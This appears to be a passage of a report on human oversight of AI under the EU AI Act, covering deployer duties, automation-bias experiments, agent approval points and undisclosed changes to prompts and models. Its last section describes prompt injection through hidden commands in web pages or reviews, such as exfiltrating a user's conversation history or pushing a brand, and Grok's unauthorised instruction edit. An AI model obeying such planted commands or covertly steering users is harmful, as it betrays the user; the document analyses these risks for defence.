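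| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Test files with deliberately wrong scores |
| Interpret the output correctly | A breakdown of each score, and a warning that a two-point difference means little |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that moves any applicant onto the shortlist |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | A control that halts scoring and holds back unsent rejections |

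The test files follow AESIA's recommendation of a "forced error mode" that checks whether people notice mistakes. Suppose the vendor adds ten fictional CVs with wrong scores to a batch of 200 real ones. If the recruiter corrects three of the wrong scores, the employer has good evidence that the recruiter is accepting most scores without checking them. Article 14(4) requires only that overseers can remain *aware* of automation bias, so a vendor might argue that a warning on the screen is enough. The draft standard has separate clauses on awareness and testing, which suggests that it calls for more than a warning.

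Engineering can provide only part of human oversight. Almost all the practices in the appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* relate to monitoring, for example through warnings on a dashboard. A warning is of little use to a recruiter who has no time to investigate it or no authority to overrule the system's score.

### The two-person check for biometric identification

Remote biometric identification systems compare people's faces or other biometric data with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Article 14(5) prohibits the deployer from acting on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

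AESIA contrasts "identification", which searches a comprehensive database, with "recognition", which searches a limited set. Relying on this contrast would be risky because the definition in Article 3(41) refers to "a reference database" and sets no minimum size. A stadium that lawfully compared visitors' faces with those of 300 banned supporters would still be searching such a database. The Act instead distinguishes identification from one-to-one verification, such as a phone checking its owner's face.

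The word "separately" matters because a second check catches more errors when it is independent. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, two checkers working independently will both confirm only about one in a hundred. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the rate remains one in ten. The draft standard therefore has clauses on the reviewers' independence and on technical measures to prevent the release of unreviewed identifications.

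The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Authorities have strong reasons to use such systems in these areas, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect. Even where the exception applies, police may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output (Articles 5(3) and 26(10)).

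### The deployer's part

Besides following the instructions for use, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Article 26(1) and (2)). The Act defines none of these four terms. For a recruiter, they might reasonably mean:

- **Competence:** knowing the job well enough to recognise a suitable applicant
- **Training:** knowing what the score measures and where the tool tends to fail
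- **Authority:** being free to invite someone the tool ranked 150th
- **Support:** having enough time, technical help and backing from managers

*Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, criticises the Act as unclear about the particular duties of those who use AI systems. Part of the vagueness is deliberate, since Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A small employer can assign oversight to its only HR manager, and a large one can set up a central team.

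Where relevant, deployers must also tell the provider what they learn from monitoring the system. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them. Read literally, the duty to suspend use and report a risk applies only when the system is used as instructed. A deployer that caused a risk by ignoring the instructions would be in breach of Article 26(1), but might not have to suspend use or report the risk.

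A "serious incident" triggers a separate duty to report. The term covers deaths, serious damage and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. An employer that discovers its tool has unlawfully marked down women may therefore have to report it, even though nobody was physically hurt. If so, it must immediately inform first the vendor, which may have caused the problem, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

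### AI literacy before and after the Omnibus

The AI literacy duty in Article 4, which covers all AI systems, extends beyond a firm's staff to others who operate AI systems on its behalf. The Omnibus weakened it, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows:

| | Original wording | Wording since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What firms must do | Take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |
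| Level that staff must reach | "Sufficient" | Firms need not guarantee any specific level for any individual |
| Role of public bodies | None in Article 4 | The Commission and Member States support firms; the Commission publishes examples; the AI Board adopts recommendations |

In recital 8 of the Omnibus, the EU legislature justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty would not suit every kind of firm and would burden smaller ones in particular. The change is fairly modest because the original duty already required firms to act only "to their best extent". An authority could previously ask whether staff knew enough for their work, but it can now ask only whether the firm took suitable steps to help them learn.

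Article 26(2) is stricter than Article 4 because it requires overseers to actually have the necessary competence and training. If a recruiter still cannot interpret a score after a one-hour online course, the course might satisfy Article 4 but not Article 26(2). Until December 2027, however, an employer that uses a CV-screening tool has only the Article 4 duty.

### Who is at fault if the reviewer has 20 seconds per file

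Suppose the CV-screening tool has a working stop control, and the employer gives its recruiter 20 seconds per file, or about 67 minutes for 200 applications. The stop control alone does not ensure effective oversight, because a recruiter who has no time to notice a wrong score will have no reason to use it.

The vendor and the employer have separate duties, so one or both of them may be at fault. Much depends on what the vendor wrote and tested:

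| What the vendor did | Who is probably in breach |
|---|---|
| The manual requires at least three minutes per file | The employer |
| The manual requires "human review" but gives no time or workload | Both |
| The vendor advertised "180 applications an hour, all human-reviewed" | Mainly the vendor, but probably the employer too |
| The vendor tested 20-second reviews, and recruiters caught nearly all the planted errors | Probably neither |

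Article 26(3) preserves an employer's freedom to organise its own resources so that it can carry out the provider's measures. That freedom is therefore a weak justification for making those measures ineffective. "Necessary support" in Article 26(2) should also include time, although the article does not mention it.

A vendor's lack of control over its customers' staffing is a weak defence, because Article 14(2) extends to reasonably foreseeable misuse. Hurried review is highly foreseeable, since employers buy screening tools largely to save time. The defence is even weaker if the vendor advertises the tool's speed, because sales material helps define the system's intended purpose. The recruiter, as an employee, owes none of these duties personally.

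The employer could also make better use of the same 67 minutes by having the recruiter check a random sample of the rejected applications. If the tool shortlists 40 of the 200 applicants and wrongly rejects 4 suitable ones, the recruiter could spend 3 minutes and 20 seconds on each of 20 files from the 160 rejections. The chance that the sample contains none of the four is (140 × 139 × 138 × 137) ÷ (160 × 159 × 158 × 157), or about 58%. Over ten similar vacancies, the chance of never drawing a wrongly rejected applicant falls below 1%.

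Sampling would therefore do little for the four applicants, but it would soon show that the tool was failing. Sampling could be effective oversight under Article 14 even though most applicants get no individual review. It would not solve the employer's problem under the GDPR, because software alone would still have rejected everyone outside the sample.

### Systems that act faster than people

Article 14 requires effective oversight of a system, not approval of every output. It therefore does not prohibit systems that act too fast for a person to approve each action, such as one that adjusts an electricity network within milliseconds. The draft standard distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert, and retrospective review. It also covers how quickly a person must react, overload, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

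The words "appropriate" and "proportionate" qualify the five abilities in Article 14(4), not the basic requirement of effective oversight in Article 14(1). A provider could argue that a stop button would be inappropriate or disproportionate for an action that is over before anyone can press it, but the provider would still need another arrangement, such as limits that people set in advance, an automatic switch to a safe state, and a person who can take the system out of service. If no arrangement would make oversight effective, the system should not be on the market.

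In one of AESIA's examples, a smart insulin pump proposes the wrong dose because of a faulty sensor reading, no doctor checks it, and the patient injects it. Reviewing the dose a week later would be too late, but a maximum dose set by the doctor would help immediately, even when the doctor is unavailable. AESIA's general principle is that systems need more extensive checks and stricter governance when people are less able to oversee them.

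Whether a person can intervene in real time depends more on how quickly a system's output takes effect than on how quickly the system calculates it. A CV-screening tool may score 200 applications in seconds, but the employer can wait two days before rejecting anyone. For most recruitment tools, real-time intervention is infeasible only if the vendor or employer has chosen to send rejections automatically.

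### Agents that take many steps

A person overseeing an agent may see its final result but not the steps that led to it. Suppose an employer asks an agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent takes 50 steps, including writing the criteria, searching for candidates, scoring CVs, sending emails and booking interviews. If each step is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of no error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist would have trouble finding an error in the criteria, because every candidate on it would meet the flawed criteria.

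If the recruiter had to approve all 50 steps, they would probably click through them without checking each one carefully. It would make more sense to require approval where an applicant could lose something or where an action is hard to undo, such as when the agent sets the criteria, excludes people or sends rejections. Article 14 does not mention agents or approval points, so the provider has to choose the approval points based on the system's risks and autonomy.

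*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), by the German technology association VDE, adds that providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override. This idea comes from recital 73, which is not binding, so "must" is too strong, but it suits agents well. Models sometimes disregard instructions, so withholding an agent's access to the email system until a recruiter has approved the list is safer than telling it not to send rejections without approval.

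Stopping an agent safely also requires more than a stop button. If the recruiter halts the agent after it has sent 90 of 180 rejections, this holds back the other 90 for now but doesn't undo those already sent. A "safe state" would need at least a record of what the agent has done, and preferably a way to correct its actions. The draft standard has separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state.

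Legal analyses of the Commission's draft guidelines have mostly considered whether agents are high-risk, rather than how people should oversee them. Freshfields reports that the guidelines require providers to assess AI systems, including agentic ones, as a whole if they jointly influence a decision about an individual. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by presenting its CV reader, scoring model and email tool as separate products. Oversight presumably has to cover the whole chain too, because a mistake by the CV reader may show up only in the emails.

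A single organisation can also be both provider and deployer. Data Protection Report warns that an employer can become a provider by creating its own agent to sift CVs. That employer would have to design the oversight under Article 14 and staff it under Article 26. It would have no outside vendor to write the manual or test how many files a recruiter can handle.

### Ordinary chatbots

No comparable oversight duty covers ordinary chatbots. Articles 14 and 26 do not require firm B to give shop C a way to monitor, override or stop the shopping assistant, or require C to assign anyone to watch it, even if it recommends canvas shoes for a week of rain. Article 50 entitles D to know that the assistant is an AI, and Article 4 concerns the staff of B and C, not their customers.

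Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose chatbot marketed for almost any task could be high-risk and therefore subject to Article 14. The provider would then have to specify suitable oversight for recruitment, credit and exam marking. Many providers will probably find it easier to exclude these uses.

### The unfinished standard

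CEN and CENELEC planned one standard for logging, transparency and human oversight, and VDE still described it that way in February 2026, but they have since split it into parts. In March, ISS (2026), Serbia's standards institute, listed a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May and covers only logging. The draft of Part 3, by then limited to human oversight, followed in August, and DIN accepted comments on it until 7 October. As of early December 2026, no final version of Part 3 appears to have been published.

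Vendors can use the draft as guidance, but following it gives them no legal presumption that they comply. According to the European Commission's standardisation request, this presumption applies only if the standard is referenced in the EU's Official Journal, and only to the requirements the standard covers.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the furthest along so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect as a harmonised standard to 14 October. EN 18286 covers the vendor's internal procedures, so it cannot replace a standard on what recruiters need in order to oversee a tool.

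CEN and CENELEC have a faster procedure for delayed AI standards. If a draft gets a positive response, they can skip the formal vote and hold comments over for the next version, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, providers may have it well before December 2027, but the first version could contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

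Employers will get less direct help from the standard, which DIN describes as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, and these would be a good place to explain how much time counts as "necessary support".

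## What experiments show about human oversight

The oversight duties assume that a competent person who can override an AI system will catch its errors. To do this, the overseer must recognise a wrong output, be willing to act, have enough time, and not introduce a bias worse than the system's own. Researchers have tested each condition, though more often with doctors than with recruiters.

### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory adviser

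The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran an experiment similar to the recruitment example (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as job and loan applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "fair" models excluded gender and nationality, which the "generic" models used.

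Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if an applicant they chose did well. About a third decided without AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They did not follow either closely, and chose the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55% of the time. But the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, still affected their choices. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

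The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy design team, concluded that human oversight alone "is insufficient to prevent discrimination". The experiment supports this, but most participants would have earned more by following either AI than by making their own choices, so the payment rewarded them for accepting discriminatory advice. A real employer that believes its tool predicts performance has a similar incentive, though a recruiter who risks a discrimination claim also has a reason to resist it.

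The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the bias in favour of Germans. The overseers' own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI, so a vendor that removes nationality from its model cannot assume that nationality will not affect the final decisions.

### Noticing a wrong output

Experienced people notice more of an AI's mistakes than inexperienced people do, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the rest.

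More recent trials use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training that included evaluating a model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

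Automation bias probably does not explain the whole difference. The comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so part of the gap arose because the other doctors lacked that help when their advice was wrong. However, the average covers all six cases and only three contained errors, so the gap on those three was probably about twice as large.

The harm can be much smaller. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. By the trial's strict definition, pathologists adopted the AI's error to the patient's detriment in only 12 of those 120 observations, which is 10% of the AI's errors and 0.2% of all observations. The overall rate was low more because the AI was accurate than because the pathologists were vigilant.

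A more accurate system may also make errors that are harder to notice. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this by showing 801 untrained reviewers pairs of different people whom four commercial face recognition algorithms had wrongly matched. Reviewers caught some of the false matches, but fewer at stricter security settings. Stricter settings produce fewer false matches, and the ones that remain are pairs of people who look very alike.

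This weakens the two-person check for biometric identification. Two checkers who each miss one false match in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if their errors are independent. But two people looking at the same near-identical faces will often make the same mistake, even if neither sees the other's answer. The researchers chose the hardest pairs at each setting, so their results probably understate how well reviewers would do on ordinary false matches. However, nine of each reviewer's 12 pairs showed different people, whereas someone checking real matches may see very few false ones and be less alert.

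### Willingness and time

Overseers who are willing to overrule a system may still do so in the wrong cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Doctors who were right kept their answer 65% of the time when the AI was wrong, and doctors who were wrong switched 64% of the time when the AI was right.

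Loyalty to an employer can also discourage people from intervening. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Only 13 people took part, all volunteers, so this does not show how common the problem is.

There is less evidence on the effect of review time. Each year, the main court in Los Angeles reviews thousands of requests for default judgments, which it can grant when someone sued over a debt does not respond. Its attorneys must check over a dozen legal requirements and spend about four minutes on each case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), trained law students rechecked 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, spending an average of 14 minutes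 on each. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, and that in 10% the court should have awarded less. No AI was involved, and the students had a detailed checklist that the court does not normally use, so time was not the only difference.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) directly tested the effect of time pressure on experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), an expert abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice. This was no more frequent under time pressure, but the experts' errors seemed larger. After filtering, the sample was too small for anything beyond descriptive statistics. None of these studies tested a pace close to 20 seconds per CV.

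### When review lowers total errors

A reviewer can remove errors by correcting wrong outputs and add errors by overriding right ones. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the errors but also overrides 3% of the 900 correct decisions. The review removes 40 errors and adds 27, so the total falls from 100 to 87. Other combinations give very different results:

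| Tool's errors | Share of errors caught | Share of correct decisions overridden | Errors removed | Errors added | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 3% | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| 100 | 40% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 100 | 70% | 5% | 70 | 45 | 75 |
| 20 | 40% | 3% | 8 | 29 | 41 |

Human review lowers total errors only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the tool's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors the reviewer catches and *f* is the share of its correct decisions the reviewer overrides. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, *d* must be more than nine times *f*, and if it is wrong 2% of the time, more than 49 times *f*. At the 2% error rate, a reviewer who overrides 3% of correct decisions cannot lower total errors, because in 1,000 decisions they would add about 29 errors and could remove at most 20.

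The same calculation works with real numbers from the dermatology trial. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors gave the right final answer in 31 of those 92 cases (34%) but a wrong one in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right (10%), so they made 92 − 31 + 67 = 128 errors in total. They were more accurate with the AI than alone, but less accurate than the AI by itself.

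In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. He proposed instead requiring institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to show that any oversight they rely on works.

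The Los Angeles court project is a partial exception. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that checks each legal requirement and cites the relevant lines in the case file, then randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the assistant were about 5 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and were more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements. But these differences from the AI were only one to three points and not statistically significant, and the students had up to ten minutes per case.

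Adding up errors also treats them all as equally serious. In the second row of the table, the 40 errors removed might be wrongful rejections and the 45 added might be unnecessary interviews. Many employers, and certainly the applicants, would prefer that outcome even though the total rose from 100 to 105. An employer can make it more likely by letting recruiters add people to the shortlist but not remove them.

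A more basic objection is that these trials mostly test how people review single decisions. Oversight under Article 14 also includes, for example, noticing that a tool rejects every two-column CV and switching it off. A trial with 12 or 16 separate cases per person can hardly measure that. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticises the field because most work is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against relying on a recruiter to correct each score than against having someone who can stop the tool.

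### A duty to enable awareness

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but includes no way to measure whether this works. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) warn in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers may treat this requirement as a duty to display a notice. The trials suggest a notice would achieve little, since wrong advice still affected doctors with 20 hours of training and recruiters who knew their AI could discriminate.

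Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the duty is on the provider, while the deployer controls some causes of automation bias, such as workload and the working environment. They would interpret the deployer's duty to assign competent, trained and supported overseers as including awareness of automation bias. This interpretation is plausible, but the article on deployers does not mention automation bias.

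Enforcement is harder still because awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely proves that someone relied too much on a machine. An authority would need to review many decisions or have an expert examine the working conditions for signs such as implausibly fast approvals. The right decision may also be unclear. In an example from the paper, a provider considers it a sign of unfairness if a tool selects women at less than 80% of the rate for men. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, but the employer may still consider the process fair. With such small numbers, selecting one more woman would remove the difference.

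Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so measures to raise awareness must actually work. This reading is persuasive, because otherwise a provider could comply by issuing a warning that nobody heeds. But fixing one detection rate for every system would be a mistake. In the table, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and overrides 3% of correct decisions improves the results of one tool and worsens those of the other. A provider that made overseers suspicious of every output might raise the detection rate and still increase total errors. Laux and Ruschemeier instead want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

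### Interfaces, training and workload

Some of the best evidence is for changes to the interface. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI, in which ChatGPT's recommendations contained serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not separate the effects of the two signals, and the light would probably be green if all the models made the same mistake.

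Explanations are less dependable. The Joint Research Centre's interface showed how gender and nationality affected the generic AI's grades, but the AI's advice still influenced the professionals. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Citations helped the law students but could mislead the dermatologists. When the AI was wrong and a doctor had initially been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The doctors themselves judged whether the citations supported the AI, so some may have seen support because the AI's answer had already convinced them. The tasks also differ, since a line in a court file can settle the date of a debtor's last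 payment, while a medical article can support a diagnosis that is wrong for a particular patient. In recruitment, a citation could help someone check whether the tool has counted an applicant's years of experience correctly, but not whether the applicant would do the job well.

Some researchers recommend that overseers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. The dermatologists did this, but in 17 of 48 cases they still switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Never showing overseers the AI's answer might work better. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the AI's suggested answers helped people when the AI was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

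Training can change what people use AI for, even if it does not make them reliable at finding errors. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to an AI assistant with specific training, the same assistant with general technology training, or the general training alone. Judges with specific training used the assistant more for improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where its answers are harder to verify. Courts with more of these judges resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly. But appeal rates are only a rough measure of quality and do not show whether judges caught the assistant's mistakes.

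Workload limits have the least direct evidence. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) for EU institutions, includes a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks after demanding decisions. These precautions are sensible, but none of the trials above compared different quotas, so employers have no tested number of CVs per hour to adopt.

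### Testing oversight before use

In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) proposed testing human oversight empirically for every high-risk use and giving overseers feedback on their past decisions. The Act does not expressly require either. Laux and Ruschemeier describe testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost.

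A basic test doesn't have to be very expensive. Suppose a vendor gives a recruiter 200 old applications, 50 with deliberately wrong scores and 150 with scores that experienced recruiters agree are right. The recruiter corrects 30 of the wrong scores and changes 6 of the right ones, so *d* is 60% and *f* is 4%. Over 1,000 decisions, this recruiter would reduce errors from 100 to 76 with a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, but increase them from 20 to 47 with a tool that is wrong 2% of the time.

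Six false overrides are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be 8%. At that rate, a recruiter using the first tool would add 72 errors and remove only 60. The vendor should test several recruiters and include many more correct scores than wrong ones. A larger share of correct scores would also make the test more realistic, because people who expect every fourth score to be wrong will look harder than they would at work.

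Employers can continue the test during normal use. The EDPS recommends regularly planting anomalies where this harms nobody, and tracking how often operators detect errors and override the system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, suggests comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. A recruiter who never overrides a tool known to make mistakes is not really reviewing its output. The employer should also compare overrides by sex and nationality, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had preferences of their own.

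The results apply only to the version of the tool the recruiters tested. The EDPS advises reassessing oversight whenever the system is updated, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the new one may make fewer but different mistakes, and recruiters who have learned to look for misread two-column CVs may not notice the new errors.

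## How instructions and inputs are altered before a user sees the output

A recruiter who oversees a CV-screening tool can read its output but usually cannot see the instructions behind it, and the same is true of ordinary chatbot users. An alteration is any change to the system instructions, the user's input or the choice of model that happens before the user sees the output and is not disclosed to them. The input includes the user's message and any documents the software retrieves. A switch to another model is not an alteration if the user is told about it on screen.

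| What changes | Who can change it | A change that helps the user | A change that works against the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Model maker, system provider, deployer | A reminder to mention emergency numbers | An order to push one brand and hide the reason |
| The user's message | Mainly the system provider | Correcting a misspelt product name | Dropping a condition such as "not leather" |
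| Retrieved material | Deployer, system provider, outsiders who write the documents | Removing fake reviews | A command hidden in a web page |
| The model that answers | Model maker, system provider, resellers of model access | A more careful model for someone in distress | A cheap model sold as an expensive one |

Employees who act without permission can also make any change that their employer could make.

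Many alterations are useful, and secrecy alone does not make one manipulative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that exposes manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. If D tells the shopping assistant about a twisted ankle and firm B's software adds a reminder to suggest seeing a doctor, D does not see the reminder but would probably agree with its aim. Shop C's line about its own brand is closer to manipulation, because D asked for boots for a wet week and does not know the assistant has a second goal. The definition does not cover honest mistakes, which can also leave the user with a worse answer.

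### Edits to system instructions

Editing system instructions is quick because nobody has to retrain the model, and the new text can affect every conversation from the next message on.

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted in replies on X. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, this person bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, prevent employees from editing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

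*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions for Grok affected users of X. It reports that xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. It appears to class the July incident, when Grok adopted racist personas, as the bad update, but *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that xAI blamed that incident on "unauthorized changes".

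A well-meant edit to a system's instructions can also make its output worse. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to make Claude Code, its programming agent, less wordy by adding a line to its system instructions. The line limited the text between the agent's actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. While investigating complaints about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after release. A shop that edits its assistant's instructions on a settings page is much less likely to notice such a side effect than Anthropic, which had made the model, written the instructions and employed engineers to test both.

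### Changes to the user's message

Before a model receives a user's message, software can rewrite it, add to it or remove part of the conversation. An early example of rewriting is DALL·E 3, the image generator that OpenAI released in 2023. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, ChatGPT rewrites a user's request before passing it on, both to get better results and to enforce OpenAI's rules, for example by removing the names of public figures. Microsoft, which offers DALL·E 3 through its Azure cloud service, does not let customers turn the rewriting off. Azure returns the rewritten text to the developer's software, so a firm that builds on DALL·E 3 can see the changes, but its users can see them only if the firm displays them.

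Automatically rewriting a user's prompt can make the result worse for the user. The Decoder describes an online experiment by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, with 1,891 participants. People using DALL·E 3 did better than people using the older DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting removed nearly 58% of that advantage. The rewriter may add detail the user did not want.

Google's Gemini is a less certain example. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after some were inaccurate or offensive. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. He mentioned "tuning" but not rewriting requests,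 so his account does not establish that Gemini altered users' messages as ChatGPT did.

Software can add a safety reminder to a user's message, or facts about the user saved from earlier conversations. It can also delete material by accident. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's old reasoning from the conversation record once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session, though it left the user's own messages unchanged. Users found the agent forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

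### Commands in retrieved material

A model receives retrieved documents in the same text as its instructions. Outsiders can therefore try to give it instructions by writing them into a web page, review or file that it will read, sometimes in a form that human readers cannot see.

Neumann and colleagues reproduce an invented example from a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues. A user asks for a basketball score, and one of the search results contains a command to send the user's conversation history to a stranger. The model should ignore the command and report the score. The example does not measure how often such attacks succeed.

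In the boot shop, a customer review might contain a hidden instruction for the assistant to praise a particular brand. Neither B nor C would have changed anything, and D would see only a recommendation.

Text that the user did not type can also affect which model answers. Anthropic's automated safety checks cover everything its Claude Fable models read, including web search results and files. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, this content can therefore trigger a block. A less capable model might then answer a harmless question because of something on a web page, although Claude displays a notice when this happens.

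### A different model

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected" (OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025)). It had found that these models, which work through a problem before answering, followed safety guidelines more consistently. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). By October, OpenAI was sending such conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025).

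OpenAI intended the switch to protect users, and a person in distress may well get better help from the second model. But users won't ask about a switch unless they suspect one, and someone who chose a model for its tone may notice only that the replies have become colder.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, had a similar arrangement in early 2026. If a request to GPT-5.3-Codex looked like risky cybersecurity work, the less capable GPT-5.2 answered instead. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* states that developers could see which model answered in their logs, but that OpenAI was still adding notices to the product itself. In a forum post, *Ask HN* (2026), one user said they noticed in February that Codex had become slower and felt different, then turned on the logs and found GPT-5.2. This is one person's report, but it fits OpenAI's description.

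InfoQ (2026) reports a related complaint from Claude Code users on Reddit, who claim that the agent hands subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expect, and that only detailed logs show this.

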